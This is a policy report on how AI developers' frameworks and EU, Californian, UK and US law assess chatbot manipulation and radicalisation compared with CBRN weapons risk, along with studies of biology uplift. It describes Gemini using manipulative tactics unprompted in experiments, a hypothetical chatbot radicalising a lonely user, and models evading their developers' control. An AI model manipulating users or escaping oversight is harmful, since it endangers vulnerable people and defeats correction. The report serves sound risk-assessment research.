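Speed matters because it determines how much harm a delay allows. If cases of an engineered disease double every three days and the authorities take 30 days to respond, 100 cases become about 100,000. If a manipulative chatbot brings ten users a month to the point of violence, the same delay adds ten more. Radicalised people can recruit others, but rarely as fast as a contagious disease spreads, so the harm grows steadily and the company has time to notice and change the model.

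Social defences are the ways other people can expose or answer manipulation. Journalists can investigate a propaganda campaign, opponents can reply to it, and platforms can remove the accounts spreading it. Google makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, expecting society to adapt and automated defences to improve.

Both arguments are reasonable for a campaign aimed at millions of people, but the argument from social defences mostly fails for one isolated user. Journalists and political opponents can't answer messages they never see, and he may have no friends or relatives who would notice he has changed. The slow pace gives other people months to help him, but that is little use if nobody knows he needs help.

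That leaves monitoring by the company and a model that challenges his views. But both depend on the company keeping control of the model. A thief could retrain a stolen copy, and the company would not see the copy's conversations. Google uses the argument to decide how well to guard the model against such theft.

The speed argument is stronger. Even if nobody notices individual users, the first attacks may lead investigators to the chatbot, and the company could fix it before there were thousands of victims. The fix would come too late for the first victims, and it depends on investigators obtaining and understanding the chat logs. Still, the argument gives good reason to expect fewer deaths than from an engineered epidemic. Google limits its claim to large-scale misuse, so it hasn't said that social defences would protect someone like the lonely man.

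### DeepMind's 2026 manipulation study

Google published its main evidence on manipulation in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The researchers recruited participants through crowd-work platforms and assigned each to one of three topics.

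- **Public policy:** participants considered a proposal such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US version, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus.
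- **Health:** they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, received one-sided information, and gave an opinion again. About a third of the participants were in each of three conditions:

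- **Explicit steering:** they had at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** they read cards that favoured one side, and didn't talk to an AI.

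Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy from propensity. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs and actions changed compared with those of the card readers. Propensity is how often the model used manipulative tactics, whether or not they worked.

They report efficacy as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, the explicitly steered model argued against people's choice of fund. Of these people, 327 switched to the fund it promoted and 175 did not, giving odds of 1.87. Among comparable people who read cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, giving odds of 0.54. The ratio of the two is 3.44. The shares who switched were 65% and 35%, so an odds ratio of 3.44 does not mean that people were 3.44 times as likely to switch.

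The first number in each table cell is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. A value of 1 means no difference from the cards, and an asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became much stronger | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
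| Switched sides | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini changed opinions more reliably than behaviour. On public policy, about 15% of people in each AI condition donated, compared with 12% of the card readers, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, 62% of people who talked to the explicitly steered model invested their bonus, compared with 52% of the card readers. In health, the non-explicitly steered model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

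Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. A developer that tested only Americans on financial questions would learn little about how the model affects Indians discussing health, and even less about how it affects an angry man discussing immigration.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was explicitly steered to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, so Gemini sometimes manipulated people without being told to. These percentages are uncertain because the automated judge agreed with human labels on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones.

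The explicitly steered model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other model, but did significantly better in only three of the twelve comparisons of outcomes. Most of the persuasion may have come from one-sided argument. If so, training a model to avoid manipulative tactics wouldn't necessarily make it less persuasive.

Two of the tactics resemble extremist recruitment. "Othering and maligning" means blaming an out-group or assigning it bad qualities, and "doubt in environment" means undermining trust in the news, institutions or the people around someone. Belief change tended to be greater in conversations that contained either tactic, and smaller in those that contained appeals to fear or guilt. These correlations are a reason to study both tactics further, but they are weak evidence that the tactics work. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for multiple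 testing, and a model may choose different tactics for people who are already easier to persuade.

The experiments have several limits as evidence about radicalisation:

- They measured opinions straight after one conversation, so they can't show whether a change lasts or builds up over months.
- Someone who moved from 49 to 51 on the scale counted as having switched sides.
- The efficacy figures include honest persuasion as well as manipulation.
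- Nobody talked to a neutral chatbot or a human persuader. Some of the effect in finance may have come from being able to ask questions about the funds.
- The researchers didn't study companionship, mental health or the targeting of vulnerable people, and for ethical reasons they couldn't try to cause serious harm.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that the study excludes dangerous subjects such as terrorism, which Google tests separately. She adds that the company is looking for an ethical way to study deeply held beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. She describes the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but her warning that the laboratory results don't necessarily predict real behaviour fits the evidence better.

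The results also don't show how close Gemini is to Google's threshold. Google hasn't published an odds ratio at which a model would reach it, and choosing one would be hard, because an odds ratio such as the 3.44 for switching funds doesn't measure how many people would die or lose their savings if someone misused the model. The study does show that a company can run a large, controlled test of AI manipulation, so the claim that manipulation can't be tested is no longer a good reason to leave it out of a framework.

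### Microsoft, Anthropic and unexplained omissions

Microsoft added manipulation to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February 2026 and, unlike Google, cited the law as a reason. The change log attributes that year's update to the EU's Code of Practice and to new laws in New York and California. Counting Microsoft, at least four of the twelve companies with frameworks now name manipulation or persuasion in them.

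Naming manipulation as a risk has changed little so far. For CBRN, Microsoft sets four levels, from repeating public information to greatly lowering the barriers for an unskilled attacker. A model at either of the top two levels needs further review and safeguards before release, and Microsoft promises to pause development if it can't reduce the risk enough. For manipulation, it sets no levels, so a model can't yet fail on that risk. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test models for manipulation and how much risk to accept.

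Microsoft's initial screening is also poorly suited to detecting manipulation risks. It selects models for closer assessment by testing general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, work with long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and software engineering. It doesn't test persuasion or conversation, so it could miss a model with modest technical skills but unusual influence over lonely users. Microsoft intends to move towards more direct tests. It also forbids customers from using its AI services to manipulate people, and argues that the risk often depends on the particular product and setting. DeepMind's results partly support that argument, since the same model had very different effects in finance and in health.

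Anthropic has announced no threshold for persuasion. Its public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covered eight versions by May 2026, lists new or revised thresholds for weapons and for AI research, but doesn't mention persuasion or manipulation. Version 3.3, for example, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The log isn't a full statement of policy, so this omission doesn't show that Anthropic considers persuasion harmless, especially as the company has tested a model's ability to run political influence campaigns.

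Most companies don't explain such omissions. SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on how well they justify excluding risks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati AI company G42 got more than 10%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but, according to SaferAI, don't explain why the excluded risks don't meet them. Cohere says it leaves out some other risks, such as nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, because it considers the research on their likelihood too immature.

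The scores predate Microsoft's update and Anthropic's version 3. They cover only what the companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may have had good reasons that it didn't publish. But SaferAI also found that none of the twelve companies published the probability or severity scores it used to rank risks, so outsiders can't tell whether a company estimated the harm from manipulation and found it small, or never estimated it.

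## What laws and government institutes require developers to assess

Since 2025, the law has required developers to assess some risks. The European Union lists manipulation alongside weapons, while California's law on frontier models covers weapons but not manipulation. The UK and US governments also run testing institutes, which influence what tests exist but can't compel companies to do anything.

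### The four risks in the EU's Code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it another way. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

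The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four "specified" risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that companies must always assess these four and also look for others. The CBRN entry covers models that make it much easier for malicious people to develop, acquire or use CBRN weapons, or that make the weapons much more destructive.

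For each risk, a signatory writes a threat model, runs tests and adds safeguards until it judges the risk acceptable. Testers must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the company can't find anyone qualified. The second exception may matter more for manipulation, which has fewer established tests. The written rules are otherwise the same for all four risks, including manipulation and biological weapons.

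The Code requires each company's framework to describe and justify how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, including the tiers it uses. OpenAI and Microsoft have both signed, but neither has yet published tiers for manipulation. Without such a standard, it is hard to see how they could show that the risk is acceptable. Companies only have to publish a summary, so they may have given more detail to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the Code.

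### Gradual radicalisation under the Code

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect. According to the Code, such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

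The case of the lonely man whose chatbot gradually turns him against a minority meets only part of this definition, though an extremist group's use of chatbots to recruit would meet more of it.

| Part of the definition | Lonely man, with no one planning it | Extremist group recruiting thousands of users |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic distortion | No | Yes |
| Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | No, he is one private citizen | Probably, if thousands count as a large population |
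| Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to democracy or fundamental rights | Yes, if he attacks someone | Yes |

A company could therefore carry out the compulsory assessment of manipulation without testing whether long private conversations make individual users violent.

It is less clear how the Code applies if a chatbot radicalises 1,000 of its 100 million users without anyone having planned it. The model reaches a large population, but nobody is targeting it. Under the Code's opening principles, signatories should resolve doubts about the list of risks in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm. The AI Office could therefore argue that 1,000 users becoming violent falls under manipulation, though the word "strategic" would still weaken that argument.

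Signatories to the Code must also consider radicalisation when they compile their own list of further risks. The Code's examples, which they must draw on, include "radicalising" content, along with illegal, violent, hateful and false content. A company can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

To decide that, it looks at three essential characteristics of a systemic risk and six contributing ones. The Code doesn't apply these characteristics to particular risks, so the verdicts below are only interpretations of its wording.

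| Characteristic | Biological weapons | Gradual radicalisation of users |
|---|---|---|
| Essential: specific to the abilities of the most advanced models | Largely | Doubtful, since a weaker companion chatbot might do it too |
| Essential: significant impact on the EU market, which includes effects on public safety | Yes | Only with many cases or very deadly ones |
| Essential: can spread at scale through products built on the model | Yes | Yes |
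| Contributing: grows with the model's abilities | Yes | Perhaps |
| Contributing: grows with the model's reach | Somewhat, though one capable attacker is enough | Yes |
| Contributing: faster than countermeasures | Yes | Usually not |
| Contributing: sets off other risks or chain reactions | Yes | Sometimes, as when one attack inspires another |
| Contributing: difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes | Beliefs can change back, but deaths are permanent |
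| Contributing: a few people can cause disproportionate harm | Yes | Yes, on a smaller scale |

Radicalisation can qualify more easily under this test than under OpenAI's five criteria. A slow harm can still qualify because speed is only a contributing characteristic, and the number of users counts in favour of including a risk. Measurability is not a criterion. Where there is too little data to assess a risk fully, the Code invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger.

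The main obstacle is the first row. If a small, cheap model can radicalise people as well as a frontier model can, the risk doesn't come from frontier abilities, so it falls outside the Code. The experts who chaired the drafting intended this. They assumed that the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, and urged the Commission to enforce it only for risks specific to the frontier. This division is sensible, but it leaves the cheaper model to other laws.

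The AI Office's later work with signatories could help developers assess gradual harm. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, CADE's account of a meeting on 17 July 2026, reports that the office presented ways to use data on how people use a model after release as evidence about systemic risk. Such data will include conversations that last for months, which a one-hour experiment can't capture. CADE's account doesn't mention manipulation, so this use of the method is possible but hasn't been announced. The office also warned that companies should relax their own limits in response to a rival's unsafe release only in exceptional circumstances. Google's framework leaves it some room to relax its limits in response to such a release.

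### California's limit of 50 deaths

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their assessments of "catastrophic risk" with each new frontier model. The act's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the assessments must cover, but the act doesn't prescribe particular tests.

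AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives that definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
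- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that is publicly available in a similar form doesn't count, an exclusion that resembles the developers' idea of uplift. A risk has to meet both the size test and the conduct test, as four hypothetical cases show.

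| Foreseeable case | Listed conduct? | More than 50 victims in one incident? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, and one attack kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same help leads to ten attacks that kill 10 people each | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot radicalises a man, who kills 60 people with a lorry | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
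| A chatbot radicalises 40 users, who kill 3 people each | Probably not | No | No |

The second and fourth cases have more deaths than the first, 100 and 120 against 60, but the per-incident limit excludes them. For radicalisation, the list of conduct is the bigger barrier. If California lowered the limit to a single death, the lorry attack would probably still not qualify, because persuading a person to kill isn't on the list. A lawyer could argue that the chatbot's conduct should count, because a human who urged someone to commit murder might be guilty of murder as an accomplice. But an accomplice normally has to intend the crime, and it is unclear what intent would mean for a chatbot.

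The final act sets a lower threshold than an earlier draft but counts deaths and injuries more narrowly. The draft's threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as MultiState reported in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording might have covered a group that carried out a series of chemical attacks, if the total was over 100, but probably not 40 strangers who each acted alone.

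The definition also affects which incidents developers must report to California. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by a model that has escaped control or been stolen. The act generally does not require a company to tell anyone if it discovers that its chatbot radicalised a killer.

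*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a jointly written report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act as a way to generate evidence on AI risks for future policy. If so, the state will gather evidence about weapons but very little about radicalisation, and the lack of evidence may then seem a good reason to keep radicalisation off the list. The act's required yearly review won't correct this by itself, because it covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer but not of catastrophic risk.

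The approach is spreading among states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois among those that have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

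### The UK and US institutes

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has no regulation to enforce and tests companies' models by agreement with them.

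The institute studies weapons risks by measuring what models know about chemistry and biology and by trying to get round the safeguards that companies put on dangerous questions. It also studies how AI influences people, although persuasion wasn't among the government's headline examples, and its researchers have run some of the largest experiments on political persuasion. Those experiments mostly concern ordinary political opinions, so they are evidence about mass persuasion more than about radicalisation.

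The US Department of Commerce renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre works with companies through voluntary agreements and tests models for abilities that matter to national security. The only influence risk its remit mentions is that foreign governments could use their countries' AI systems to influence Americans. In September 2025, it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. The test didn't measure whether people believed the models' answers.

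Neither institute was explicitly told to study how a chatbot might radicalise its users. The American remit has political reasons behind it. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the institute's new name, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship. A month later, the White House told his department to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risk. A programme to measure how chatbots change political beliefs would have looked like what the administration had just promised to stop, while a programme on nerve agents would not.

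### Treaties, speech and weapons expertise

Governments agree unusually widely that chemical and biological weapons should be banned. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban their development and possession, and almost every state has joined both. In 2004, the UN Security Council ordered all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A developer that stops its model from helping with nerve gas therefore supports a rule that its home government and nearly all its customers' governments already accept.

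The agreement is weaker for the rest of CBRN, because five states keep nuclear weapons under the main nuclear treaty and others have them outside it. The treaties also do not require anyone to test AI models. They make weapons an easy subject for governments to agree on. That is a reason to act on weapons first, but it does not show how many people AI-aided weapons might kill.

No similar agreement exists on radicalisation. UN members have argued for decades over a general definition of terrorism without settling on one. The main UN treaty on civil rights does require states to ban national, racial or religious hatred that incites violence. But the US accepted that requirement only as far as its own free-speech law allows, and most of the largest AI developers are American.

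American law protects much extreme speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A chatbot could spend six months agreeing that a minority has ruined the country without meeting that standard. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

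California had required social media companies to disclose how they defined and moderated several kinds of content, including "extremism or radicalization". In 2024, a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on controversial political questions. The state later agreed not to enforce those provisions. SB 53 also requires companies to publish assessments, so a similar requirement for radicalisation would have been an obvious target for a lawsuit. The act's findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the concerns, but don't give this legal risk as a reason for omitting radicalisation.

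The difficulty goes beyond American law. To test whether a model makes people more extreme, someone has to decide which beliefs are extreme, and a government that makes this decision could use it against its opponents. Many people who think that abortion is murder or that their government is illegitimate will never hurt anyone. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by testing whether a model's replies endorse killing after a long conversation, instead of testing for extreme beliefs. That test would be much easier to defend, but it would miss the earlier months in which the model reinforces a lawful grievance.

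Governments also have weapons knowledge that developers lack, such as classified nuclear research, so Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency on a tool to recognise dangerous nuclear questions. That expertise is a good reason for the institutes to do weapons tests themselves, but a weaker reason to leave out radicalisation, because police and intelligence services know how extremists recruit, and some of that knowledge is secret too. The British government is also willing to judge early signs of radicalisation, since it requires schools and hospitals to look out for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, although critics have long accused the programme of treating lawful opinions as suspect.

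### How far terrorism and online-safety law reaches chatbots

Defenders of the ranking can reply that AI law doesn't need to cover radicalisation because other laws already do. Most countries punish people who recruit terrorists or encourage terrorism, and online-safety laws require platforms to remove terrorist material. If an extremist group uses a chatbot to recruit, prosecutors can charge its members.

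The reply is weaker when there is no human recruiter. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, tried out extremist chatbots and pointed out in 2024 that only people can commit terrorism offences. He thought it would be hard to find a person legally responsible for what such a chatbot said. A user who planned an attack would be guilty, but by then he would already have been radicalised.

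Online-safety laws mostly concern material that people share. The EU's regulation on terrorist content requires hosting companies to remove it within an hour of an official order, but covers only material available to the public, so private conversations with a chatbot generally fall outside it. Britain's Online Safety Act requires companies to assess the risk that users will encounter terrorist content. As passed in 2023, it covers services that let users share content with each other or search the web. A chatbot that does either can fall under the Act, but one that only talks to its user in private may not. Ministers have since promised to extend the duties on illegal content to more chatbots, but those duties would not cover legal material, which may be much of what radicalises a user.

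The EU's AI Act has a separate ban that fits his case better than the Code does. It forbids AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. One victim is enough, and the ban applies even if nobody intended the distortion. But a chatbot that seems to agree sincerely with its user may be neither manipulative nor deceptive, in which case the ban wouldn't cover it. The ban also doesn't require developers to run any particular test for radicalisation before release.

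California has shown that lawmakers can require assessments of harm in private conversations. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to commission independent child-safety audits, assess risks every year and have a procedure for users who ask about self-harm. Lawmakers could extend this model to chatbots that encourage violence against others, but free-speech objections would be stronger when adults are discussing politics or religion.

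## Trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology

OpenAI's case for tracking biological weapons depends partly on the risk being measurable, which is one of its five criteria. Companies can measure what a model knows about biology much more easily than whether that knowledge would help an untrained person do laboratory work. The largest public trial of that question, published in February 2026, found no clear advantage from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards by then, though neither claimed to have proof that its model was dangerous.

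### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Both groups attempt the same task, and the uplift is the AI group's result divided by the other group's. If 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 out of 100 succeed with AI added, the uplift is 1.5. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more determined than people who don't.

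Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute. Some researchers ask for a written plan and have experts grade it, and others set problems on a computer. The most realistic and expensive substitute is harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. None of these test other things a real attacker would need, such as a way to get the materials and the will to continue after months of failure.

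An uplift figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting chance of success. An uplift of 1.5 could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 2 in a million to 3 in a million. Nobody has a reliable figure for the starting chance of success with biological weapons.

### Two trials of written plans in 2024

The first well-known trials compared planning with and without a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) describes a red-team study, in which experts play the attackers. According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), each team planned a hypothetical attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

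A few days later, OpenAI published its own comparison, with biology experts and students as participants. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people should not treat either result as conclusive. A small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none. RAND had only 15 groups of three, so one gifted or careless team could noticeably change the average. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* highlights a passage in which RAND acknowledged this weakness.

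Few developers followed with trials of their own. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with reporting a trial. It apparently left out OpenAI's GPT-4 study, published eighteen months earlier.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study that tested beginners in a laboratory rather than on paper. They attempted a common but complex procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The study was too small to give a statistically significant result.

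Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates and all with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the separate filters that companies use to stop dangerous biology answers, so the filters can't explain a poor result.

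All participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks represented building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

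Before the trial, the researchers had chosen their main measure, which was how many people completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
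| Kept cells alive, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Three central tasks, statistical model | | | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, statistical model | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

P is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

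Only nine people completed the central tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so the first row is poor evidence about which group did better. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial was too small. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

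The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill, which produced the estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. They did this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed beforehand, but it makes much better use of the data.

### What the interval rules out

Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by between 0.74 and 2.62. At the low end, AI would make a beginner about a quarter less likely to succeed, perhaps because of wrong advice that sounds confident. At the high end, it would make success more than two and a half times as likely. The same model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

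The trial therefore left open whether AI helps beginners. Its results make a fivefold or tenfold uplift very unlikely for a typical task, at least for people and models like those in the trial.

Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without it. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had completed 21 of them. This partial progress would matter if an attacker had more than eight weeks.

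Small gains at each step could multiply if the steps were independent. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of five such steps, success at all five would be 5.8 times as likely. But steps are rarely independent, because someone who is good at one tends to be good at the next. In the statistical model, AI made success at the three central tasks together only 1.32 times as likely.

The interval also doesn't cover several differences between the trial and a real attack:

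- The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.
- Participants did the tasks separately and didn't have to join them into one project. The DNA task was also simpler than it would usually be.
- Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could do both.
- The models date from mid-2025. Later ones may help more, especially if they come with specialised biology tools.

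The first two probably made the work easier than a real attack, while the last two probably understate what AI could now do for a persistent person. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, helped fund the trial, and a finding that AI helps little is convenient for its members. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance and kept the judges blind, which leaves little room for a funder to influence the result.

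### High test scores and modest laboratory results

Before this trial, much of the public evidence for concern came from tests of the models themselves. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It consists of practical questions about virus experiments, many with images. In the hardest format, which requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one, experts average 22.1%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's test results, notes that even the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts.

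Hong and colleagues did not find that AI transformed novices' laboratory work, even though a model can beat virologists at questions about virology. The uplift on computer-based tasks is large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks and found that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory one. The two ratios measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit on computer-based tasks does not carry over to laboratory work.

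Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices were failing to get the best answers out of the models, or perhaps to recognise them. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but those requests were no more likely to be correct.

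Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Poor use of the models may partly explain this, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Still, the heaviest users were no better at growing cells than the others.

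These findings support the criticism that question scores are a poor guide to physical skill, but they don't show that physical skill is a strong barrier. More than half the people without AI kept their cells alive, far more than the researchers had expected for a task biologists normally learn from a mentor. Some experts had told Anthropic that the need for hands-on knowledge might be overstated. If they are right, beginners are more dangerous than people thought, with or without AI.

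### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4 before Hong and colleagues had started. Its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also required them until the company had determined that a model was far enough below that threshold.

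Anthropic ran its own uplift trial, using Claude models with their safeguards removed. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, a 1.70-fold uplift, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a 2.53-fold uplift, though every plan contained at least one critical failure.

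Anthropic considered uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and uplift of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that level to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems right for such a small trial. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each of the two averages. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

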